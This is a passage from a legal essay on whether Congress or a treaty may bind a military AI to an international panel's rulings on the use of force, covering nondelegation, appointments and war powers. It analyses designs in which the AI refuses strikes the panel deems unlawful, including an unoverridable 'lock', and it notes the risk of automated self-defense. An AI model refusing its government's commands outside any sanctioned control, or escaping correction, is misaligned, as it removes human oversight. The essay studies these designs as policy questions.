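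Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined her opinion and wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President has his own constitutional responsibilities and powers. Supporters of the treaty might quote that remark. But Kavanaugh also objected to delegations to independent agencies, because the President cannot remove their heads at will and voters then have no elected official to hold responsible. The President would have even less control over the panel, whose members he could not remove at all.

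### Can Congress delegate its military powers?

Eight months later, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. The Court based its decision on the meaning of the statute, but two justices argued in separate opinions about which of its powers Congress could delegate.

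Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent that no other justice joined, would apply the nondelegation doctrine only to "core legislative power," which he defines as the power to make rules under which the government can take a person's life, liberty or property. He thinks Congress may freely delegate its many powers that once belonged to the British Crown, such as the power to raise armies. In 1791 Congress let President Washington raise 2,000 troops at his discretion.

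Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that Article I calls all of Congress's powers legislative and makes no such distinction among them. He read Thomas's theory as allowing Congress to permanently hand over even the power to declare war, which Thomas had not listed. He also cited early drafts from the Constitutional Convention that called raising armies a legislative power. In 1798, four members of the House objected on nondelegation grounds to a bill letting the President raise up to 10,000 men. The bill passed, but Gorsuch found no member who had replied that the doctrine did not apply to armies. Thomas thought the early statutes were better evidence than the debates.

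Both men were writing about delegation to the President. Neither said that Congress could delegate to a foreign panel, and their theories have to be stretched to cover one.

Under Thomas's view, limits on a defense AI probably fall outside the core, because they restrict how the government uses its own equipment and take nothing from a private person. But the history he relies on concerns Congress returning royal powers to the executive, which is weak support for transferring them to a foreign body. Under Gorsuch's view, the power to make rules for the armed forces is legislative, so Congress would have to give the panel at least an intelligible principle to follow. He allows that the doctrine may apply with less force where the President and Congress have overlapping authority, as they do over the army, but the panel has no constitutional authority that could overlap with Congress's.

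The same difficulty arises with the precedent that supporters of broad delegation usually cite, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. The Court upheld the ban and suggested that Congress may delegate more freely in "foreign or external affairs" than at home. Justice George Sutherland reasoned that the government's foreign affairs powers came from national sovereignty itself, and had passed from the British Crown to the Union without depending on the Constitution's grants. *Sovereign Power Constitutionalism* (Bradley 2025) observes that such theories appeal partly because the Constitution's text seems to omit many powers that Americans take for granted. But a theory that the nation has inherent power over its foreign relations does not explain how a foreign judge could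 exercise that power.

Gorsuch reads *Curtiss-Wright* narrowly. He agrees that the doctrine must account for the President's independent powers but hesitates to find anything more in the case. The statute covered one class of goods and two countries. Before imposing the ban, the President had to consult other governments in the Americas and find that the ban might help restore peace. Congress required him to hear foreign opinions on a military matter but left the decision to him, much as the advice version of the example treaty would.

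### Pesticides and decisions made after ratification

The closest an American appeals court has come to deciding the question is a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use on strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, eventually required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, but its members could make exceptions for "critical uses" at later meetings. In March 2004 they agreed that the United States could use 8,942 metric tons in 2005. No more than 7,659 tons could be newly produced or imported, and the rest would come from existing stocks. They also said that each country should take its available stocks into account.

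The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule allowing the maximum in each category. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should have cut new production further because American stockpiles were large. The Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol," which the group read as binding the agency to later decisions by the Protocol's members.

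The group lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The court held that the members' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The court was interpreting a statute and a treaty, and it did not hold that Congress lacked the power to make the decisions binding.

Judge Raymond Randolph's opinion discussed the Constitution as a reason for reading the statute narrowly. If the decisions were law, he wrote, then Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He imagined the United States signing a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, after which the three countries' representatives met and agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. In his view,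 nobody would think they had changed American law. Randolph said the group's reading would raise "serious constitutional questions," which the narrow reading let him avoid answering.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. The members' decisions had filled gaps in the Protocol without interpreting its text. He considered it an open question whether a tribunal's judgment would bind the United States in domestic law if the country had agreed to obey that tribunal. *Medellín* later answered this for the International Court of Justice, but only under the treaties in that case. The example panel would interpret Article 2(4), so it resembles the tribunals in Edwards's open question more than it resembles the methyl bromide meetings.

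Two details of the case help the treaty's supporters. First, Randolph wrote that the executive branch remains free to make international agreements that constrain its own behavior, within the limits of statutes and treaties. A defense AI, unlike a strawberry farm, is part of the executive branch's own behavior. Second, Congress had already accepted one kind of later decision. The Protocol lets its members make certain "adjustments" without a new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include them. Nobody in the case challenged that definition.

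Congress has also shown how to avoid the problem. When it ordered the EPA to phase out methyl bromide, it told the agency to be no stricter than the Montreal Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998." Members of Congress could read that schedule before they voted. If the Protocol's members later chose a faster phaseout, the limit in the statute would not change.

### The argument against a foreign decision-maker

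The constitutional argument against the ruling version has four premises. First, whoever makes a ruling that an American defense AI must obey is exercising the legal authority of the United States. Second, the Constitution specifies who may exercise that authority and how they get their positions. Third, the panel's members do not meet those requirements. Fourth, neither a statute nor a treaty can exempt them from those requirements. If all four are true, Congress cannot make the panel's rulings binding.

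Whether the first premise holds depends on how the ruling reaches the AI. In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) separates decisions that bind under American law from those that bind only internationally. He argues that only the first kind raises a serious constitutional question, because with the second kind American politicians must still act and voters can blame them. He was answering Edward Swaine, who largely defended international delegations in a 2004 *Columbia Law Review* article but doubted that this distinction mattered much, since international obligations can change what a government does regardless of their status in domestic law. McGinnis replied that many foreign acts affect the United States without becoming its law.

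Defense AI makes Swaine's doubt harder to dismiss. If a President ordered the Pentagon to build the ruling version without a statute, American courts would give the panel's decisions no legal force, so under McGinnis's test Congress would have delegated nothing. Yet the AI would refuse to carry out the port strike as soon as the panel voted against it. Older international obligations took effect through an official who could decide whether to comply, whereas here the official decides once, when approving the design. The arrangement stays within American control because the President can still change that design.

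The second premise relies on several parts of the Constitution, including the procedure for making law, in which both houses of Congress pass a bill and the President signs or vetoes it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitutional Problems Raised by Domestic Convictions for Foreign Crimes* argues that this procedure leaves no room for foreign governments. It objects to the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal offense to trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, so a foreign legislature can change what counts as a crime in the United States. Courts have not accepted this argument, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected it in 1988 in *United States v. Rioseco*, a case about fish from Bahamian waters. If Congress can tie a criminal statute to future Bahamian law, an objection to tying military software to a panel's future rulings must rest on more than the fact that foreigners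 will make them.

A second objection rests on the Appointments Clause, under which the President appoints the federal government's principal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President, courts or department heads appoint lesser ones. The Supreme Court has held that anyone who exercises substantial authority under federal law must be appointed in one of these ways. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), Yoo argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention's international inspectors would exercise such authority over American citizens without being so appointed, and that nobody answerable to American voters would therefore have chosen them. By one congressional estimate, about 10,000 American sites could qualify for searches by these inspectors.

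Defenders of such arrangements reply that the clause covers only people who hold office under American law, which international inspectors do not. McGinnis finds this reply inadequate and asks how inspectors who act only under international law can change the rights of Americans at home. One possible answer is that American courts routinely enforce the awards of private arbitrators, whom no President appointed. But courts can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy, and the ruling version has no such exception.

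Yoo's objection is weaker for defense AI in that the panel would not search anyone's factory and its rulings would restrict only the government. But it is stronger in that the power to stop a missile strike is surely substantial. If a federal statute gave the rulings their force, the panel's members would look much more like people exercising authority under federal law than if a President had simply chosen to follow the rulings.

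Arms control has produced a similar dispute about the Senate. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle questions about compliance and decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon. The commission could also change the treaty's protocol, which contained the rules for inspections, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' basic rights and obligations. Ford (2010), in *Crying Fowl?*, compared this with *Schechter Poultry*. The Senate had to consent to the original protocol, but American and Russian diplomats could then rewrite it without the Senate's consent. He suggested that the Senate attach conditions, such as requiring its consent to any change in the commission's powers.

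Ford complained that the President could bypass the Senate. Russia could not outvote the United States on New START's two-party commission, which worked by agreement. The example panel can rule against the United States by three votes to two, so it needs a better defense than that commission did. It would still help for the Senate to adopt Ford's remedy and consent to the example treaty on the condition that the panel interpret Article 2(4) and never add to it.

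### What a treaty can authorize

McGinnis disputes the last premise. He argues that the Constitution permits binding international delegations if the President makes them by treaty, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but that an ordinary statute is not enough. His main evidence is the Jay Treaty of 1794 with Britain, which set up commissions to decide several disputes from the Revolutionary War. One commission handled debts that Americans owed to British creditors. Its decisions were to be conclusive, even though the Senate had not confirmed most of its members.

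Alexander Hamilton defended the treaty in a January 1796 essay, arguing that the treaty power covered every sort of agreement usual among nations and that the two-thirds requirement guarded against abuse. When the House later debated whether to fund the treaty, Congressman John Page of Virginia objected that it created a kind of supreme court unknown to American law. McGinnis thinks a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, a limit the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), but can create a tribunal that the Appointments Clause and the rules about federal judges would otherwise forbid.

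The debt commission is a good precedent for a panel that restrains a government, because the United States had promised to pay the awards itself when creditors could not collect. It is also a warning about how such bodies end, since the American members walked out in 1799 and the two governments later settled the claims for £600,000. No court had to decide whether Page or Hamilton was right. An award of money to a merchant is also very different from a veto over a military operation.

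From 1817, Britain made treaties with several countries to create joint courts that could condemn slave ships. The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, according to Martinez's *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*. The United States refused for decades to take part, on constitutional grounds, which seems at first to count against giving such decisions to an outside body. *The Constitutionality of International Courts* (Kontorovich, 2009) treats this refusal as a forgotten precedent against American membership in bodies such as the International Criminal Court. It quotes an American warning that a court with power to try the guilty would also "pronounce upon the fate of the innocent".

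But the United States did join, by a treaty with Britain that the Senate approved in 1862, during the Civil War. Martinez notes in *Slave Trade on Trial* that the joint courts had civil jurisdiction, so they could condemn a ship without imprisoning its crew. *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution* (Martinez 2011) reexamines the history in reply to Kontorovich. McGinnis discounts the early refusals for a different reason, arguing that they came too late to show what the Constitution's framers meant.

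Forty years of refusal show that serious officials thought the Constitution stood in the way, and the treaty of 1862 shows that a later President and Senate disagreed. The courts created under that treaty appear never to have tried a ship, so the treaty is weak evidence of what the United States will tolerate in practice. The refusals were largely about exposing American citizens to foreign judges without the protections of an American trial. They therefore matter less for defense AI than for the International Criminal Court, because a panel that rules on a missile strike puts no citizen on trial.

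### Is it just another delegation?

The *Harvard Law Review* note gives the simplest reply to the critics, that courts should treat international delegations like domestic ones. It questions whether foreign bodies escape control as completely as critics say. An international organization that wants to keep the United States as a member has reason to consider American preferences. Some treaties give the United States a veto, and many let it withdraw. Congress also knows that delegates may depart from its wishes, and it can refuse to delegate when the safeguards look too weak.

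On sovereignty, the note compares a treaty to a contract. A person who can make binding promises has more options than one who cannot, and a country that can bind itself to an outside decision can obtain commitments it could not otherwise get. The note also expresses doubt that judges are well placed to decide which delegations are worthwhile. American courts have largely given up limiting the breadth of domestic delegations because they could not find a workable line, and the note argues that there is no reason to expect them to find one for treaties.

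This is persuasive about breadth but less so about control, because the example treaty removes the safeguards that the note relies on. The United States has no veto on the panel, and under the lock it could leave the treaty but would not recover its AI. The note admits in a footnote that there is a tension between valuing a delegation partly because it binds the government and defending it partly because the government stays free. Its answer is that the Constitution may permit a moderate amount of each. A rival deciding whether to trust the United States would want to know exactly how much freedom the government had kept and would hope it was little, while a judge deciding whether the treaty was constitutional would hope it was a lot.

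### The four versions under the doctrine

The version in which the panel only gives advice raises no delegation problem, because officials hear the panel's opinion and decide for themselves. The FCC does the same with estimates from a private company, as the President did after consulting other governments in *Curtiss-Wright*.

The text version is nearly as safe. Congress or the Senate would approve the existing wording of Article 2(4) and its exceptions, just as Congress approved the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood in October 1998. Someone would still have to interpret that wording, but the Pentagon, which answers to the President, would train the AI. The obstacle is statutory, because the required treaty or statute does not yet exist.

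Whether the government may commit to following an outside body's rulings is unsettled, and the answer may depend on whether it does so by presidential order, statute or treaty. A presidential order has the best chance of being upheld, since the President would be limiting his own branch and could stop following the rulings. If Congress makes the rulings binding by statute, it must say so clearly, and the statute would still face the objections based on the lawmaking procedure and the Appointments Clause. If McGinnis is right, a treaty would overcome those objections, and the remaining obstacle would be getting 67 votes in the Senate, which is hard. If Yoo is right, overcoming them would take a constitutional amendment or a change in how the Court reads the Constitution.

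Congress might improve the odds by forbidding the AI to assist any attack on foreign territory that the panel has found unlawful, instead of telling the AI to obey the panel. The prohibition would then be Congress's own, and the panel's ruling would trigger it. McGinnis thinks this goes too far. In his view, Congress can make a President's power depend on a fact, such as interest rates passing a certain level, but not on the approval of people outside the President's control, such as the heads of certain banks.

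The Supreme Court has allowed something close to what he rejects. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection compulsory at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. The Court said that Congress had merely placed a condition on its own regulation. The case does not settle whether Congress could give this decision to the panel, because the growers were Americans voting on whether a finished set of rules should apply to them, while the panel would be foreigners deciding what a disputed rule means. But it does show that a law can be constitutional even when its application depends on a decision by people outside the government.

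The lock is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. The panel would hold continuing authority over federal property, and no American official could overrule it. Even if Congress repealed the statute, the AI would stay as it was until the panel agreed to change it. Gorsuch worried in *Learning Resources* that Congress might be unable to retrieve powers it had given to a President. That concern is stronger here, because a President eventually leaves office. The Jay Treaty is a weak precedent for the lock, because its American commissioners could and did walk out. A court that took Kagan's emphasis on control seriously would probably hold the lock unconstitutional.

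### Requiring an American official to adopt each ruling

Congress could meet most of these objections by providing that the panel's rulings have no effect on the AI until a named official, such as the Secretary of Defense, adopts them. The panel would then make recommendations, and an officer appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate would decide whether to follow them.

The 1988 free trade agreement with Canada let panels of American and Canadian experts issue binding decisions on certain import duties. McGinnis, then a Justice Department official, told a Senate committee that giving the decisions direct effect would violate the Appointments Clause. Congress kept the panels but added a fallback to the implementing law. If the courts held the binding effect unconstitutional, the President could accept a panel's decision as a whole, and the American trade agencies would then have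 to act on it. Courts dismissed lawsuits over these panels and their successors under the North American Free Trade Agreement without deciding the constitutional question.

Some scholarship also supports giving the executive wide discretion over which rulings to adopt. *Major Questions About International Agreements*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, argues that courts should not use the nondelegation doctrine to limit the powers Congress gives the executive to make and carry out international agreements. Congress cannot write its instructions for these agreements as precisely as it can for a domestic program, because foreign governments have to agree to the terms.

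The port strike case clearly shows the drawback. The panel votes three to two that the strike is unlawful, and the ruling goes to a Secretary of Defense who serves the President who ordered the strike. The Secretary declines to adopt the ruling, and the AI helps with the strike. This leaves only a public refusal by a named official, which might embarrass the government and would give Congress something to investigate. A rival that feared a surprise attack would gain little more from this than from the advice version.

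Congress might try to keep the adoption step and recover some of the restraint by ordering the Secretary to adopt every ruling. But a Secretary with a legal duty to adopt them would have no decision to make, and a court could conclude that the panel was still deciding. A Secretary who adopted every ruling out of habit would not raise this problem, because Kagan gave no weight to how often the FCC changed the company's estimates. Congress might instead give the job to an official whom the President could not fire at will. That official would be more willing to say no to a President, but the arrangement would face Kavanaugh's objection to independent agencies.

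Under the variation on Justice Stevens's waiting period, the AI refuses first and the President or Congress may lift the refusal afterward. This preserves much more restraint, but a foreign ruling takes effect before any American has agreed to it. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* made a similar complaint about an FCC rule under which the carriers' payment rate counts as approved after 14 days. Kagan rejected it because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the rate before the 14 days began. No American official would have reviewed the panel's ruling in this way. Congress would have a better argument if it imposed the pause itself, for instance by barring the AI from assisting for 48 hours after any adverse ruling, and required an official to adopt the ruling to extend the refusal.

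A President could also adopt the rulings in advance. At the end of 1988, President Reagan signed an executive order accepting all decisions of the Canadian trade panels, in case the fallback was ever used. A similar order for the example panel would let the AI refuse the port strike immediately and on an American official's authority. A President who wanted the strike would first have to revoke the order, but could do so with a signature.

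## War powers and an outside veto on the use of force

Opponents of the example treaty could accept that Congress may let outsiders trigger some laws and still object that war is different. The Constitution specifies who decides whether the country fights, and it does not include a foreign panel.

### Who decides on war

Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, as well as to raise and regulate the armed forces. An early draft let Congress "make" war. In August 1787 James Madison and Elbridge Gerry persuaded the Constitutional Convention to change the verb to "declare", which would leave the President "the power to repel sudden attacks".

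The Supreme Court upheld that defensive power in the *Prize Cases* (1863). After Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports while Congress was out of session. The Navy seized several merchant ships, whose owners argued that a blockade requires a war and that only Congress can declare one. Five of the nine justices sided with Lincoln. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a President "has no power to initiate or declare a war", but that when a foreign nation invades, he is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force" and need not wait for Congress.

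Most American military operations are neither declared wars nor responses to an invasion. Congress last declared war in June 1942. It has since authorized some wars by statute, including both wars against Iraq, and Presidents have ordered many smaller operations alone. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that a President may do this if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war in the constitutional sense. But the office accepted in a 2018 opinion that a President must seek Congress's approval before military action that would bring the country into a war.

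The test leaves Presidents a lot of room against weak opponents. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* argues that it would probably constrain them far more against another major power, where even a small operation could grow into a large war. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, most scholars are stricter and think a President could take the country into a full war on his own authority only in self-defense.

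Congress tried to regain some control with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A President who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, he must end it within 60 days, or 90 if he needs the extra time to withdraw safely.

Under the executive's test, a President would almost certainly order the port strike without asking Congress, since a single strike looks much smaller than a war. So the panel's veto would mostly restrict Presidents acting alone. If Congress created the veto by statute, it would be using its own powers over the armed forces to limit strikes that it now rarely gets to vote on.

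### Sending Americans to war

Many people who object to foreign control of American forces are thinking of an outside body that could send Americans to fight. American lawmakers have guarded against this since at least 1919, when Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed joining the League of Nations on the condition that the United States would owe other members military help only if Congress approved it in each case. The Senate never consented to membership.

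Congress was more generous to the United Nations, within limits. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements in which members promise forces to the Security Council. Section 6 of the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the President negotiate such an agreement but requires Congress to approve it. After that, the President "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to supply the promised forces when the Council asks for them. The section does not authorize supplying any other forces. Congress would have voted once, on a force of known size, and the United States could still have vetoed any call for it. No country has signed an Article 43 agreement, so this permission has never taken effect.

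North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950. Two days later the Security Council, which the Soviet Union was boycotting, recommended that UN members help repel the attack. President Truman committed American forces and never asked Congress to authorize the war, in which more than 36,000 Americans died. Finucane (2019), in *Presidential War Powers, the Take Care Clause, and Article 2(4)*, shows that the administration's constitutional defense relied heavily on the President's duty to carry out the UN Charter. This argument was weak because the Council had only recommended action and section 6 of the UN Participation Act had reserved to Congress the decision to promise troops.

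The North Atlantic Treaty, which the Senate had approved a year earlier, is more carefully worded. Its members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". Under Article 11, they carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". An attack on Norway would therefore oblige the United States to respond, but the President and Congress would settle between themselves who decides on war.

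Section 8(a)(2) of the War Powers Resolution bars inferring authority to send forces into hostilities "from any treaty heretofore or hereafter ratified" unless Congress has passed a law that specifically authorizes sending them. Congress could repeal this section because it is a statute, but a treaty that let foreigners declare war for the United States would also conflict with Article I.

The example treaty does not do this, since its panel can only find an attack unlawful. It might still help a President start a war indirectly. Suppose the panel votes five to zero that the port strike is lawful self-defense. The President could cite the vote as a reason not to consult Congress, much as the Office of Legal Counsel cited a Security Council resolution when it defended the bombing of Libya in 2011. *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* (Bradley and Galbraith 2016) examines the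 international and constitutional rules on force together because scholars usually treat them separately, and the panel's vote illustrates how a ruling under one set of rules could affect the other. Congress could prevent this with one sentence in the implementing statute stating that a favorable ruling does not authorize any action.

### Does a veto give the war power away?

The constitutional objection to a veto is that the Constitution assigns the war power to Congress, with a defensive share for the President, and that neither may give it away. A body that can veto a use of force holds part of that power, so on this view a law or treaty that creates the veto is void.

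The first premise is open to dispute, since Justices Gorsuch and Thomas disagree about how freely Congress may delegate its military powers even to a President. Even if it is true, the objection depends on whether promising not to use a power transfers that power to someone else.

The United States has made such promises before. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, the parties condemned war as a solution to international disputes and agreed to "renounce it, as an instrument of national policy". The Senate consented by 85 votes to 1. In 1945 it consented to the UN Charter, including Article 2(4), by 89 to 2. If every promise to refrain from war gave away the war power, both treaties would have been unconstitutional, which few people believe.

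Blackman (2017), in *U.N. Charter Article 2(4) and the Supreme Law of the Land*, comes closest. He was answering Marty Lederman, a law professor and former Justice Department official who argues that Article 2(4) binds the President in domestic law. Blackman thinks this would violate the separation of powers because of its effect on Congress's power to declare war. His concern has some merit, because the House votes on war but not on treaties. A President and two-thirds of the Senate could therefore use a treaty to restrict a decision that belongs partly to the House.

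The usual answer is that Congress can legislate again. In American courts, a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, so Congress could still declare war despite Article 2(4), and the House would vote on the declaration. If Congress had bound the AI to the panel by statute, the House would also have voted on that commitment.

Neither precedent involved a panel like the one in the example treaty, however. Before the Kellogg–Briand Pact was signed, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg wrote to the other governments that each nation "alone is competent to decide whether circumstances require recourse to war in self-defense". The Charter did give an outside body, the Security Council, authority over the use of force, but the United States has a veto there. Both treaties therefore offer more support for a ban on aggression than for letting someone else apply that ban to the United States.

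A better precedent is a group of treaties that Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan negotiated before and during the first months of the First World War. In the treaty of September 1914 with Britain, the two countries agreed to send any dispute that diplomacy could not settle to a standing commission of five members. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and the two governments chose the fifth member together. The commission had up to a year to report. The parties promised "not to declare war or begin hostilities" before it did, but each was free to act as it liked afterward.

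The Senate accepted a promise that neither country would begin a war while a commission with a non-American majority was still working. The promise covered a declaration by Congress as well as an attack by the President. But it only required a delay, and the commission's conclusions were not binding. The treaties with Britain and others are therefore good precedents for a version of the example treaty in which the AI refuses for a fixed period, but weaker precedents for one in which a ruling stands until the panel changes its mind.

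Congress's freedom to legislate again also separates the ruling version from the lock. Under the ruling version, Congress could declare war on the country that owns the port and order the Pentagon to remove the limit from the AI, so it could take back any power it had lost.

Under the lock, Congress could pass the same declaration and the AI would still refuse. How much this matters depends on how far the armed forces rely on the AI. The United States can fight without it if it only plans cyber operations, but if it guides most missiles and coordinates most aircraft, Congress could declare a war that the country could not effectively fight. At that point the United States would have transferred its power to go to war, rather than made a promise about using it, and the objection succeeds. The Constitution would bar the lock because a treaty cannot take away a power that Article I gives to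 Congress.

### The executive's view of Article 2(4)

The ruling version depends largely on whether a President who attacks another country in breach of Article 2(4) also breaks American law. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 1989 that he does not, in an opinion signed by William Barr, who later served twice as Attorney General. It reversed a 1980 opinion that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could not lawfully seize suspects abroad in violation of international law. Six months later, American forces invaded Panama and captured its leader, Manuel Noriega.

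Most of the Justice Department's 1989 opinion concerns the FBI's statutory powers and customary international law, with a few paragraphs on the UN Charter. Barr reasoned that Article 2(4) of the Charter is not self-executing, because when to use force is among the most political questions a nation faces. He called whether to obey a treaty that is neither self-executing nor implemented by statute "a political issue rather than a legal one". He therefore concluded that the executive "has the power to authorize actions inconsistent with Article 2(4)".

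Critics mainly attack the middle step. *Maduro Capture Operation and the President’s Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, argues that Barr confused whether a judge can enforce a treaty with whether the President must obey it. Many statutes bind officials even though nobody can sue under them. The Constitution calls all treaties supreme law and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in 2008 that this duty covers treaties "whether self-executing or not".

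The Justice Department has taken a different position in court. When Noriega claimed the rights of a prisoner of war, the government acknowledged that the Third Geneva Convention was the law of the land and questioned only whether judges could enforce it. Finucane also cites Korea, where Truman claimed the authority to send troops because the Charter was a law that he had to execute. Finucane argues that a President who draws power from the Charter in this way should also accept its limits, and that a President cannot override Article 2(4) alone, though Congress can by passing a later statute.

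The critics have the stronger argument about the middle step, since a rule that courts will not apply can still be a rule. But Barr has some support in *Medellín*, where Chief Justice Roberts described non-self-executing treaties as lacking domestic force without a statute. Because judges are reluctant to rule on the use of force, the Justice Department's opinion guides the executive branch whether or not it is right. In January 2025, Durbin asked the Attorney General to withdraw the opinion.

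On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Ten days later, the Justice Department released a redacted memorandum that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had signed on December 23 (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). The office's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room* lists it among released records, which are separate from the office's formal published opinions. The memorandum cites Barr's opinion extensively, according to a CNN report carried by the California television station KION.

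According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, Gaiser's office accepted that the operation would be a use of force and an armed conflict under international law. The office did not claim self-defense, and wrote that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as "a direct or imminent threat to U.S. forces". It declined to decide whether the operation would violate the Charter, reasoning that international law "does not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law" in such a case.

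The memorandum's constitutional analysis used the two-part test. The plan involved ground troops, more than 150 aircraft and a route past as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites. The office still concluded that the President could find this fell short of war, partly because officials had told its lawyers there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or for unrest in Venezuela. Just Security objects that earlier opinions had counted careful planning in an operation's favor, while this one gives officials a reason not to plan.

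The administration defended the war with Iran differently. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire paused the fighting on April 8. On April 21 Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, published a long defense of the war under international law. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* describes it as the administration's fullest statement on the subject. Rubinstein wrote that the United States was acting "well within the recognized contours of international law", including the law of self-defense, as quoted by ThePrint. Davit Khachatryan, in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, rejects this claim because Iran was not attacking either country when the strikes began and was still negotiating over its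 nuclear program.

By June 2026, the Justice Department had published no legal opinion on the Iran war, and members of the U.S. Senate asked President Trump to release any that existed. They also asked for the reasoning behind his May 1 notice to Congress, which treated the hostilities as "terminated" around the end of the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The senators argued that treating them as terminated contradicted the resolution and the executive branch's own past interpretations.

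Under the example treaty, an AI that applied the text of Article 2(4) would have had an easy decision about the Venezuela operation, because the government's own lawyers offered no exception that covered it. For the Iran operation, the decision would have depended on who determines what counts as self-defense.

Barr's opinion is a weaker objection to the example treaty than its reputation suggests. In a footnote, he excluded from his argument treaties that Congress has implemented by statute and accepted that these "do have domestic legal effect", although he thought a President could denounce them. He also objected to reading the FBI's statutes as if they followed international custom, because that would "delegate to foreign nations the power to define" American law, but he said only that courts should not presume Congress intended this. If Congress plainly ordered the Pentagon to build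 AI that respects Article 2(4), the opinion would give a President little reason to ignore the order, so the obstacle is mostly statutory on the executive's own reasoning.

Jack Goldsmith, who once led the Office of Legal Counsel, thinks such legal arguments have little effect on Presidents. His *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, published in Executive Functions, argues that the only real constraints on a President's use of force are political, because the executive's lawyers permit almost everything and courts decline to intervene. An AI that refused an unlawful strike would be a new kind of constraint, because it would work without a judge or a cooperative lawyer. That would make it more useful to a rival and give a President more reason to oppose it.

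### An incoming missile

Suppose a hostile state fires a missile at San Diego that will arrive in less than half an hour. The AI can help shoot the missile down under any version of the example treaty, because an interceptor that destroys one over the Pacific does not attack anyone's territory.

The difficulty begins when American satellites show launch crews preparing to fire again and the President orders the AI to help destroy the site. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits this attack on foreign territory, since it preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and one plainly has. A careful panel of five jurists would almost certainly agree, but it could not meet, examine the evidence and vote before the second missile was launched.

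If the AI had to wait for an outside panel's approval before helping respond to an attack already under way, the treaty would conflict with the *Prize Cases*. Justice Grier thought the President was bound to resist an attack without waiting even for Congress, so it is hard to see how Congress could make him wait for a panel. To avoid this constitutional bar, the treaty must leave the AI free to help first, with any review afterward.

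This freedom is also dangerous because a machine that responds to an apparent attack may start the conflict itself. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer Says, "War"?*, identify automated self-defense as one of two main ways in which AI could enter decisions to go to war. In November 1979, American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. If an AI that could strike back on its own had made the same error, a self-defense exception would have allowed it to respond to the exercise as an armed attack.

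### A preventive strike

Now suppose nobody has fired anything. Intelligence agencies report that ships are unloading long-range missiles at the foreign port and that crews could have them working within a year. The President wants to destroy them now, while it is easy.

The President's defensive power is much weaker for preventive strikes, because there is no sudden attack to repel and there is time to ask Congress. The executive would instead rely on its two-part test and argue that a single strike is not a war. Even if that is right, Congress can restrict such operations. In 1973 it cut off money for combat in Indochina after August 15, and President Nixon signed the law and stopped bombing Cambodia. Congress could likewise forbid the AI to help with preventive strikes. Whether it may let a foreign panel decide which strikes the ban covers is unsettled, and is more a question about delegation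 than about war.

International law offers the President limited help. The traditional standard comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from a missile that may work next year does not meet that standard.

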